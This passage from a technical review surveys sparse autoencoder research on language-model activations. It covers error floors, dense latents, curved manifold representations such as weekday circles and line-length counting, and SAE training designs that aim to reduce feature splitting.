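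Earlier parts of the model can be used to predict some of the error. Each activation vector is the sum of the previous layer's vector and the outputs of two components, attention and a small network called an MLP. SAE reconstructions of these three inputs predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and between 6% and 10% of the total error. These predictions could help researchers who trace a computation through several layers, but they leave most of the error unexplained.

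### Features that are almost always present

SAEs are designed on the assumption that features are rare. A feature present on a third of all tokens breaks this assumption, and an SAE must use one of its few active latents on each of those tokens to represent it. Such dense features could account for some of the linear error that remains in very wide SAEs. Engels and colleagues extrapolated their curves and found that the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, so the remaining error could include a dense linear component.

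In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, come from the model or from faults in SAE training. They took the directions of all the dense latents in an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed those directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

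This is good evidence that the activations contain a dense part. Many of the latents also have a recognisable function:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Some respond to nouns, verbs and other words that carry most of the meaning.
- Some in the last layers promote words that start with a particular letter.
- Some affect how certain the model is about the next token, without favouring any particular token.

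Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues had seen such pairs in GPT-2 and thought that one latent might be cancelling the other's errors. Sun and colleagues interpret each pair as two halves of a single line, which an SAE must represent with two latents because a latent's activation can't be negative. On this interpretation, both latents represent the same feature, so the second latent reflects neither an extra feature nor a curved manifold.

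Some of the pairs seem to change their meaning from text to text. In one text, one pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues increased one latent of such a pair, the model's continuation often moved towards the subject that this latent had marked in the same text. Examples from other texts predicted the change much less well. If one direction can stand for different things in different texts, listing every direction would not list everything the model represents.

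Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They think some may be noisy mixtures of rare features, which would make them a symptom of missing features. Dense latents also reveal only the dense signals that SAEs represent, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining error is dense.

### Curved activations and the error floor

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometric Wall* that the shape of the activations determines the floor, the error that remains however wide the SAE is. They measured the errors of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Only six layers had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate a floor. In five of those, a power law with a constant term for the floor fitted better than three similar formulas. Within each model, the floor was higher in layers where the activations varied locally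 in more dimensions and formed a more curved shape.

Since these properties tend to be correlated in real models, Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds with 4 to 16 dimensions and varying curvature. On those with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell as the SAEs got wider. Curvature was the better predictor of the error at the largest width, 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

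Zaher and colleagues attribute the floor to the manifold's curvature. An SAE with k active latents approximates the activations near a point with a flat piece of at most k dimensions. A curved manifold bends away from any flat piece by an amount proportional to its curvature and the square of the distance from the point. A manifold with d dimensions can bend in up to d(d + 1)/2 further directions, so matching its slope and bend can take d + d(d + 1)/2 active latents. For d = 15 this is 135, well above the 50 active latents in their main comparison.

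This explains why the error falls slowly, but it doesn't prove that the error has a floor. A larger SAE can cover the manifold with smaller flat pieces, and the gap between each piece and the manifold shrinks with the square of the piece's size. With unlimited latents, the gap disappears. Shi and colleagues likewise note that curvature alone does not imply a permanent error. Zaher and colleagues say they have not shown what happens at infinite width.

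Their measurements of real models don't favour manifolds over discrete features either. They measure curvature by comparing each vector's 30 nearest neighbours with its 200 nearest, to see how much more the larger group spreads outside the main local directions. A model with only discrete features would also register as curved, because the larger group would include tokens with other features, which point in new directions.

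Limited training could also exaggerate the floor. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train an SAE fully grows roughly as N^0.6 to N^0.65, where N is the number of latents. A million latents should therefore need about 12 to 15 times as many tokens as 16,000, but the widest Gemma Scope SAEs received only four times as many. Zaher and colleagues removed 19 of their 212 measurements before fitting their curves because those measurements, mainly from the two largest widths, didn't follow the expected pattern. Engels and colleagues found the constant nonlinear error in Gemma Scope SAEs, so part of it may reflect unfinished training.

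### Errors that the usual score hides

Newer SAEs can appear to have almost no error. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba. Nearly all of this variance lies along one direction, because the model produces a few enormous activations that help control its attention. The SAEs left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

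If this dominant direction has a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w).

For Qwen, the usual score understates the remaining error by a factor of about 890. Across all the models Delisle and Tan tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left unexplained 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Delisle and Tan also checked public SAEs. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the error outside the dominant direction was only 2% to 5% higher than the total FVU, so this problem can't explain the results of Engels and colleagues. In Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection, it was about twice the total. In Qwen Scope, it was nearly 100 times the total, but only about 3% higher after they excluded vectors of extreme size, as the SAEs' developers had done in training.

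A large error therefore persists in newer SAEs, but these comparisons don't show whether it levels off as the SAEs grow. Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs on just 5 million tokens and made them only four times as wide as the activation vector. Testing whether the error levels off in newer SAEs would require fully trained ones of many widths with the same L0, and a score that leaves out the dominant direction.

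Engels and colleagues suggested adding a small dense channel to SAEs, and Delisle and Tan tested a simple version. They removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained an SAE on the rest and then added the direction back. With 64 active latents, this reduced the error outside that direction by 34% for Qwen, but by only 1% to 5% for the other models. A single dense direction therefore explains little of the remaining error in most of the models.

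In the same experiment, ordinary TopK SAEs used between 38 and 106 latents together to rebuild the dominant direction, and SAEs trained with different random seeds used different sets. On tokens with enormous values, about 63 of the 64 active latents in three of the models were partly aligned with this direction. One latent could have represented it alone, but TopK has no penalty on total strength that would favour this solution. Doubling the width of the GPT-2 SAE left the typical number of these latents at 64, so they don't split endlessly. But they show that dozens of latents can represent a feature that is neither a manifold nor a collection of separate features.

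## Curved representations measured inside models

The number of latents an SAE uses for a concept doesn't reliably show the shape of the model's representation, so the evidence for manifolds has to come from the model's own activations. Researchers look for a curve in the activations, move an activation to another point on the curve, and check whether the output changes to match. The best-known example is a circle representing the days of the week.

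### Circles of weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues searched for multidimensional features by sorting the latents of GPT-2 SAEs into 1,000 clusters with similar directions. They rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted them along their principal components. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had similar circles for weekdays and months. The first component usually measured overall strength, so the full shapes are more like cones than circles.

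They call a feature reducible if it splits into independent parts or into parts that never occur together, and they built a score for each case. The separability index measures how much information the plane's two coordinates give about each other, at the rotation that makes this amount smallest. The index is zero for independent parts but not for a circle, because knowing one coordinate of a point on a circle always limits the other. On a unit circle, for example, if one coordinate is 0, the other must be 1 or −1.

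The mixture index looks for a narrow band that contains as many of the points as possible. For a direction v and an offset c, it measures the share of points f for which

|v·f + c| < 0.1 × the root mean square of (v·f + c),

and it reports the largest share that any choice of v and c can give. If two equally common features never occur together, each is zero on half of the points, so the index is at least 50%. For points spread evenly around a circle, it is about 22%.

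These scores can't distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate points on it. The best band across a regular heptagon contains two of its seven corners, which gives an index of 29%. Engels and colleagues observed that the weekdays lie at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B did about as well on weekdays and missed only one month question. The researchers then trained a linear map to read the position on the circle from the activation vector for the day or month in the question. They replaced that position with another day's or month's, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the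 answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector, so the two coordinates of the position carry nearly all the information about the day or month that the model uses to answer.

At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane from the SAE cluster worked nearly as well as the trained map. It put the new answer's score 2.01 above the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for the trained map. When both were applied to layer 6, the SAE plane still gave 2.32, but the trained map had almost no effect. The cluster captures a structure that the model uses, although no single latent represents it.

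A circle in the activations does not by itself show that the model uses it to compute answers. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and others, which found that Llama works out such questions with ordinary base-ten addition.

### What lies between the weekdays

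Most of these interventions moved the model's representation from one known day to another. Engels and colleagues also tested points across the plane and found that the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. But the question asks for a weekday, so the answer falls into one of seven categories regardless of what the points between days represent.

Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", after which the next token is rarely a weekday. They moved the vector for the day around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect near the end of the model. Little changed near each of the seven days, and most of the change occurred between them. These stable regions around the days also extended outward beyond the ring, like spokes.

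Moving the vector at layer 28, close to the output, produced a much smoother change. A late vector translates almost directly into scores for the next token, so blending two vectors there also blends the scores. Smooth steering near the end of a model is therefore weak evidence for a continuous representation.

Time of day, the obvious candidate for filling the gaps between days, does not fill them. Changing the hour moves a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases with no connection to time, such as "very rainy", move a day about as far as changing the hour does. The main axis for clock time is also nearly perpendicular to the weekday plane, at 88 degrees.

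In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text, the vectors for any one weekday were widely scattered. To find out why, the researchers put each of the seven days into the same excerpt. Most of the scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven distinct clusters.

Llama therefore seems to represent the day and the hour as separate parts, with seven discrete values for the day. This is closer to the combination reading than to a continuous week. The evidence is limited because the scores for weekday names account for much of the sensitivity pattern, and Gupta and colleagues are unsure how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations. Weekdays are also an unfavourable case for continuity, since people name only seven of them. The researchers leave continuous concepts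 such as colour for later work.

### Distance along a curve and difference in meaning

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) examines what distances between activation vectors mean when a model represents a continuous quantity. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. For years, the distance might be the number of years between them, and for hues, the angle between them on the colour wheel. A feature that is only present or absent has a single value.

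They assume that a model represents each of these values with its own direction, which changes continuously with the value. A circle of hues must then appear as a closed loop in the activations, though the loop may bend in complicated ways. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the two directions depends only on the distance d between the values and falls as d grows.

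From this they prove that lengths along the manifold are proportional to distances in meaning. The main step is short. For two directions u and v of length 1, the squared distance is

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

For nearby values, the cosine is approximately 1 − ad², where a is a positive constant. Substituting this gives

‖u − v‖ ≈ √(2a) × d.

Each small step along a path is √(2a) times as long on the manifold as in the space of values, so the whole path is longer by the same factor. The length of a straight line between distant points has no such fixed ratio to their distance in the space of values, because the line cuts across the manifold's bends.

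The rippled curve for orientation in InceptionV1 is an example. The shares of variance that Fel and colleagues measured in its three planes imply that the curve is about 1.6 times as long as a plain circle. If the loops in those three planes make up the whole representation, each degree of orientation still takes up the same length of curve.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colour names and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. They estimated distances along each manifold by linking every point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links. The distances between dates had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days separating them. The colours formed a loop that followed the colour wheel, but the fit was weaker, even after the researchers removed pale colours, ambiguous names and some outliers.

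The years appeared in almost perfect order, but they were not evenly spaced, and recent years were further apart. When the researchers measured distance by the logarithm of 2019 (the year OpenAI released GPT-2) minus the year, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. The researchers chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

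The theory also helps explain why the representation of a simple quantity z might bend through several dimensions. The next step of a model's computation often takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. If that step uses only z, an arc in two dimensions is enough. If it also uses z², z³ and other powers, weighted sums can recover them only if the curve extends into further dimensions, so the smaller bends may be useful to the model.

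Modell and colleagues conjecture that much feature splitting comes from SAEs whose latents trace such manifolds. They don't test this, because they compare named values rather than SAEs of different widths. Their definition of a feature also allows discrete sets of values, so a good match between distances and meanings doesn't by itself show that points between those values are meaningful.

### Counting characters in a line

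A stronger case for the manifold reading comes from the number of characters in a line, which takes many values in ordinary text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, infer the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word fits. In one example, the line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line.

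The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with a dictionary of 10 million latents. Ten of them responded smoothly to the number of characters in the line. For example, one fired between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Two were active at most counts, and the latents for longer lines covered wider ranges.

Averaging the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 gives a winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance of these averages. Reconstructions from the ten latents follow nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates still explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, so an accurate linear readout doesn't prove that a model stores a quantity along a straight line.

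Claude uses this curve to predict line breaks. When the researchers removed the main dimensions of the count from an early layer, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting other tokens. In the aluminum example, they could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the count with the average for another count in only the six dimensions.

The character count also meets the two requirements for a continuous representation much better than the weekdays do. Every count between the centres of two latents occurs in ordinary text, and the model has to distinguish it from the others to break lines in the right place. The counts are whole numbers, though, and simple classifiers that predict them from the activations are typically off by about five characters. Still, one short rule covers all 150 counts, so the family of latents is reducible whether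 or not we call the curve continuous.

### What the curve saves

Replacing the ten latents with a curve simplifies the set of directions only slightly, because the latents need ten directions and the curve needs six dimensions plus a description of how it bends. The curve does more to simplify the explanation of how the model compares the count with the line width.

Claude represents the line width on a similar curve at the token that ends each line. Attention heads, which compare the current token with earlier ones, then align the two curves. Before this step, the directions for a count and an equal width have a cosine of only about 0.25. Some heads transform these directions so that the cosine is almost 1, and also shift one curve along the other. Each count then matches a slightly larger width, so the head responds when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.

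A single attention head can't measure the remaining space precisely. For example, one head produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads use different shifts, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values in this range. Such shifts would be impossible if the model stored the count on a straight line, because a linear transformation can't slide a line along itself.

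Suppose that ten latents also cover the line width. The same comparison then has three possible descriptions.

| Description | Parts for the count | What one head's comparison requires |
|---|---|---|
| A separate direction for every count and width up to 150 | 150 directions | 22,500 pairs |
| Ten latents for each quantity | 10 directions | 100 pairs |
| Two curves | One curve in 6 dimensions | One transformation and its shift |

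Gurnee and colleagues call the burden of the longer descriptions a "complexity tax". A list of latents and their interactions can be correct and still hide the simple rule behind them. In the last step, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. Describing this arrangement is also much shorter than listing every word length and amount of space.

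The researchers doubt that they would have found the curve without the latents. They first trained classifiers on quantities they had guessed in advance, which went poorly because they had not thought to distinguish the current character count from the line width. Describing the manifold also requires knowing which quantity to measure, which is much easier for characters in a line than for most of what a language model represents.

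### When the counting dictionary grows

Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found that their latents covered very similar ranges of the count. They conclude that larger dictionaries do not tile this curve ever more finely, and suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, fixes where the latents begin. A circle has no such starting point, which may make its tiling less consistent between SAEs.

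Another kind of splitting also appeared. Three latents all fired when the line had roughly 20 to 45 characters. One did so for every line width, one fired more for long lines, and the third fired more for lines close to their limit. These latents combine the character count with the line width rather than dividing the count more finely. The combination reading therefore describes this splitting better, even though the model represents the count itself as a manifold.

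T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeats the line-break experiment with publicly available models. It finds SAE latents with similar hill-shaped responses to position, and reports that automatic descriptions of the latents often miss their role in counting. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of latents that looked vaguely related to line breaks until they tested them on text with controlled line widths. Researchers could therefore easily mistake a latent that covers one stretch of a manifold for a separate, obscure feature.

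### Fragmented curves in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues looked for the same pattern across several concepts and SAE designs. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 activations from Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK distributes the active latents across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together. The researchers analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

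For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after there were more latents than dimensions spanned by the manifold. This is their evidence that these SAEs mostly dilute manifolds.

Individual latents each responded to a limited stretch of a curve. On the curve for years, the ten most relevant latents in each SAE had smooth, overlapping ranges, except for those that fired once every ten years. On the temperature manifold, Goodfire gives the example of one latent for cold weather at one end and another for extreme heat at the other. These look like two separate features if you read only their labels, and you can tell that they are the ends of one scale only by looking at the rest of the group.

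The researchers sampled points throughout the space around the weekday manifold and coloured each one by its most active latent. The borders between colours depended on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs divided the space into wedges by angle, while L1 SAEs tended to produce straight boundaries. This fits the view that an SAE's design determines where it divides a manifold. But many of the sampled points may be far from any vector the model produces, and all the SAEs could still classify the days the same way in ordinary text.

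These results show fragmentation but not endless splitting. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the width of the activation vector. A single doubling is too little to tell whether the number of latents on a manifold keeps growing, levels off or grows only through combinations. The line-break study is more informative on this point because it used three dictionaries, but it covers only one family of curves.

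Bhalla and colleagues also steered the model between points on these manifolds, and its descriptions of temperature and names for colours changed smoothly and predictably. As with the weekdays, smoothness alone doesn't show that the points in between have meanings of their own. Temperature allows a better test, because a model with a continuous scale should pass through "cool" and "mild" on the way from freezing to hot.

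Finally, they used the Ising method to group latents without specifying the concepts in advance. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. Grouping latents by direction had worked much worse in a comparison on known manifolds.

### Position in a 3D model

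In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that one model represents position in space discretely, even though position is continuous. They studied Dora-VAE, which compresses a three-dimensional object into a set of vectors and rebuilds the object from them. Each vector has 64 numbers and corresponds to one point sampled from the object. They trained an SAE with 512 latents on the vectors for 53,000 objects, with about eight latents active per vector.

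Most latents fired in stripes, each covering one or more bands along a single axis, although three latents, one for each axis, might seem enough to represent position. Gradually removing a latent's contribution made parts of the object vanish and appear elsewhere, rather than slide across the space between. Replacing one latent's contribution with another's moved the affected parts to the second latent's region without changing their local shape.

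Miao and colleagues repeated the removal about 848,000 times, in steps of 5%. The reconstruction error typically changed little at first, then rose quickly and levelled off, giving an S-shaped curve. The curve was steepest for the latents with the greatest effect on the object. They conclude that these latents act like on/off switches.

We would also expect these stripes if the SAE were tiling a manifold. The researchers describe discrete elements that fire in separate regions and together represent a continuous position. The model also receives each point's coordinates through a positional encoding. These encodings are usually made of waves of several frequencies, which would produce latents that fire at regular intervals. Llama's latents for the last digit of the year repeat similarly.

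The S-shaped curves don't rule out a manifold either. If a latent covers one stretch of a circle, reducing its contribution moves the activation vector towards the centre, not along the circle to the next stretch. A sudden change on that route is little evidence about the points on the circle itself. The model's decoder may also make the curves steeper, because it estimates whether each point in space is inside the object, and the answer is usually close to yes or no.

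A more direct test would slide a point across an object in small steps and record its vector at each step. If the vector jumped between a few positions, the model would have discrete states. If it moved steadily while different latents switched on and off, the apparent discreteness would come from the SAE. The existing experiments show that the latents have real and distinct effects on position, but they don't rule out either possibility.

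### How much of a model is curved?

Most of the known manifolds represent time, number, colour, temperature or position. The line-break study adds word lengths and table rows and columns, which are also counts. Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds ubiquitous in language models, but their evidence comes from concepts they chose whose values vary continuously. Their examples show that such concepts often have curved representations, but don't establish that most concepts do.

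The wider search by Engels and colleagues gives a rough idea of how rare recognisable cases might be. When they ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of their two scores, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The other 25 clusters in the top 28 may have contained unrecognised manifolds, or none. Combining the scores differently moved months down to 105th.

The researchers could not explain why they found so few interpretable examples. They may have failed to understand some of the shapes, their clustering may have been too weak, most manifolds may have more than two dimensions, or such features may really be rare. Finding three interpretable clusters in a thousand therefore doesn't establish how common manifolds are in GPT-2, let alone in a current model. The count also gives little information about how much of the variance in activations manifolds explain, since a common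 manifold could account for much more of it than a rare one.

Published pictures of manifolds can mislead readers about how common manifolds are. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) uses a dictionary whose latents can each describe a curved shape. Dooms and Gauderis report spending about an hour selecting their main examples, and they also show the first four latents unselected. One of these four combines two unrelated groups of words, one with "global" and "international" and the other with "think" and "feel". A curved shape in a plot may therefore be a mixture with no single meaning.

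There is less evidence for manifolds without an obvious order. Like dates and numbers, political bias and scientific uncertainty have a natural scale, from left to right or from certain to uncertain. A better candidate is a model's degree of belief in several possibilities, because with three or more possibilities the probabilities have no single order. Engels and colleagues cite work by Adam Shai and others in which a small transformer, trained on the output of a simple random process, represents the probabilities of what comes next as a fractal. In a real language model, however, Gupta and colleagues found that sentences that were uncertain between two weekdays moved the activation inwards along one day's spoke or the other's, rather than filling the space between them.

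The methods favour ordered quantities. Someone who knows the order of the years can easily check whether they form a curve. Modell and colleagues note that their approach needs a reasonable guess about the distances between values, and that there is no obvious guess for emotions. Researchers could therefore miss manifolds for emotions, writing styles or kinds of argument even if they are common. These manifolds might also have many dimensions, like those that could absorb the most latents in the allocation model.

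The known curves are unlikely to explain most feature splitting, even if there are many more like them. The character count used ten latents in a dictionary of 10 million. If ten were typical, 10,000 such curves would use only 1% of the dictionary. Dilution and combinations with other features could multiply that share several times, and Llama's manifolds use more latents than necessary. But manifolds could take up most of a very wide SAE only if there were an enormous number of curves, or many common shapes with several coordinates each. The shapes measured so far mostly have one or two coordinates.

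## Whether differently designed dictionaries stop splitting

Several groups have tried to reduce splitting by changing how they train SAEs. If a new training objective produces less splitting with equally good reconstruction, the old objective caused at least part of the splitting. That result wouldn't by itself show whether the old latents were pieces of manifolds or combinations of features, because most of the new objectives discourage both.

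Such an experiment also can't show that the old loss rewarded splitting, since trained SAEs don't always reach the lowest loss. Theory predicts that an SAE may merge two features into one latent if one never occurs without the other, but Plascencia found no merges in 200 trained SAEs. A new design might therefore reduce splitting only because training happens to reach a different solution.

### Nested dictionaries

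Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next like Russian dolls. Their main SAE has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation vector without help from the rest, and so must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Apart from a minor term that keeps latents from going unused, the loss is the sum of the five squared errors:

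loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Suppose the smallest dictionary has separate latents for red and green, and a larger one adds a "red-and-green" latent. If only the combined latent fires when both colours are present, the larger dictionary reconstructs the vector perfectly, but the smallest reconstructs nothing, so its error is 2. If the separate latents fire, both errors are zero. Similarly, if the smallest dictionary covers a circle with four latents and a narrow tile from the larger one fires in their place, the smallest dictionary has an error of 1. The nested loss therefore discourages both combined latents and narrow tiles.

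Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same width on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. With 40 active latents per token, the ordinary SAE used about three latents for each first letter, while the nested SAE used about one. The absorption rate fell from 49% to 5%. The nested SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary SAE. Giving the larger dictionaries more weight in the loss reduced the harm to the model's predictions but increased absorption.

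They also trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The nested design's scores mostly held steady or improved with width, while those of other designs often got worse. The kind of splitting these tests measure therefore seems to have nearly stopped in the nested design, but tests on 26 first letters provide little evidence about the tens of thousands of other latents.

A nested SAE can have specific latents alongside general ones. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the general latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents had a general latent without such gaps, as well as latents for "Lily" and "Sue". These names are presumably common in such stories, so the example doesn't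 show what happens to rare features.

Bussmann and colleagues also repeated the meta-SAE test, which breaks latents into shared parts. In the widest SAEs they compared, these parts explained 55% of the variance among ordinary latents' directions and 42% among nested ones. This share rose with width for ordinary SAEs but stayed roughly constant for nested ones, which fits the combination reading, under which wider ordinary SAEs contain more combinations. The 42% still shared among nested latents could come from combinations that the new loss didn't remove, or from real features with similar directions.

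The improvement did not carry over to every model. When Dalili and Mahdavi trained nested SAEs on GPT-2 with 24,576 latents, first-letter absorption was higher than in BatchTopK SAEs at all three sparsity levels they tried. With 120 active latents, it was 38% in the nested SAE and 25% in the BatchTopK SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also states that nesting does not guarantee the same latents in every training run or at every sparsity level.

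### A penalty on similar latents

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single dictionary and adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of tokens. Suppose one latent fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens. Its L1 penalty is proportional to 100, and the total is the same if two nearly identical latents fire on 50 of those tokens each. The new penalty squares each latent's values, adds them up over the batch and takes the square root. One latent contributes √100 = 10, but two contribute 2 × √50 ≈ 14.1, so splitting increases the penalty.

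The penalty pairs each latent with the one whose direction is most similar and multiplies the pair's contribution by the square of their cosine. It applies almost in full to 24 latents spaced around a circle and vanishes for four latents pointing up, down, left and right. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned. For example, it would discourage separate latents for base64 letters and digits if their directions were similar, even if the model distinguishes them.

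This is the cleanest test of the objective's role because reconstruction didn't get worse. In five training runs on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, average absorption fell from 19% to 7%, while the score for preserving the model's predictions went from 0.962 to 0.963. On Llama-3-8B, absorption fell from 15% to 4%, and this score again barely changed. The training objective therefore causes much of the absorption in these SAEs.

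The results provide less evidence about splitting. The ordinary SAEs needed an average of 28.5 latents to represent the 26 first letters and the new ones needed 27, but this difference is within measurement uncertainty.

Bussmann and colleagues' ordinary SAE used three latents per letter, on the same layer and at the same width, but it had only 40 active latents per token, whereas Jin and colleagues allowed 100. When Jin and colleagues trained on the same text as Bussmann and colleagues, their ordinary SAE still used only 1.15 latents per letter. A shortage of active latents seems to explain much of the splitting, which Bussmann and colleagues attribute to "myopic training objectives". This agrees with Peng and colleagues' theory that a large enough ordinary SAE recovers general and specific features together.

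Jin and colleagues did not vary the width, so their experiments can't show whether splitting would return in a larger SAE. They found no sign that rarer letters, such as Q and X, showed more absorption, but they checked this on an ordinary SAE. Fewer than 1% of the latents trained with the penalty went unused, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether the rest include rare features.

### Groups of latents as the unit

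The subspace-aware SAEs of Dalili and Mahdavi divide their latents into groups, usually of six, and turn each group on or off as a whole. The encoder computes a vector for each group, with one number per latent, and only the groups with the longest vectors stay active. The numbers can be negative, so a single group can represent the whole circle of months. An additional penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

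The researchers tested this on artificial vectors, each containing four of 256 features that spanned 1 to 16 dimensions. They counted how many latents or groups accounted for most of each feature's reconstruction.

| Dimensions of the feature | TopK latents, 64 active | TopK latents, 32 active | Groups of 16, 4 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 1.0 |
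| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 1.2 |

TopK used about two latents per dimension when 64 latents were active, as in the experiments by Michaud and colleagues. With only 32 active, it spread the largest features over hundreds of latents and still explained less than half of their variance. This supports the covering theorem's idea that splitting becomes severe when too few latents can fire together. Groups avoid this severe splitting, but when enough latents can fire, they only replace a limited number of latents with a single unit.

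On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi tested ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, US cities and animals. With 24,576 latents and 120 active, absorption averaged 24% for the groups and 46% for the nested design, the best of the ordinary ones. However, the groups preserved the model's predictions less well. This table gives a fairer comparison, using settings at which the designs preserve predictions about equally, with 12,288 latents in every SAE. A prediction score of 100% means the model predicts text as well as it does with its original activations. The last column shows how accurately up to six latents identify the member of a family, such as which weekday a text mentions.

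| Design | Active latents | Prediction score | Family absorption | Member identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 30 | 98.7% | 47% | 52% |
| Matryoshka | 30 | 98.7% | 27% | 53% |
| Groups of six | 120 | 98.5% | 26% | 78% |
| TopK | 60 | 99.2% | 43% | 66% |
| Matryoshka | 60 | 99.2% | 46% | 60% |
| Groups of six | 240 | 99.3% | 37% | 68% |

The groups needed about four times as many active latents to reach the same reconstruction score. At the lower score, they had about half as much absorption as TopK but no clear advantage over the nested design. At the higher score, the differences in absorption were no larger than the variation between training runs. The groups were much better at identifying members at the lower score, but only slightly better at the higher one. Changing the unit therefore helps keep related values together, but less so when reconstruction has to be more accurate.

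With 240 active latents, absorption rose from 37% in the SAE with 12,288 latents to 46% at twice that width and 58% at four times that width, where TopK had 59%. These figures measure gaps in the general units, not the number of units per family, so they don't directly show whether the groups kept splitting.

### Whether groups give a shorter description

If the manifold reading is right, units with several dimensions should describe activations in fewer bits than single latents do at the same error. Fel and colleagues tested this on the vision model DINOv3 with block-sparse featurizers, which use small blocks of directions as units. They estimated the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, the position within each block, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

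The main saving comes from specifying which units are active. Specifying which 64 of 32,768 single latents are active takes 664 bits. If the same latents are grouped into blocks of four, specifying 16 of the 8,192 blocks takes only 164 bits. But an SAE that can activate any 64 latents leaves a smaller error, so blocks aren't automatically better.

Fel and colleagues found that blocks gave a shorter description than single latents at every width and sparsity they tried, with a permitted error of 20% of the variance. The best block size was between two and four dimensions. When they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used only about three.

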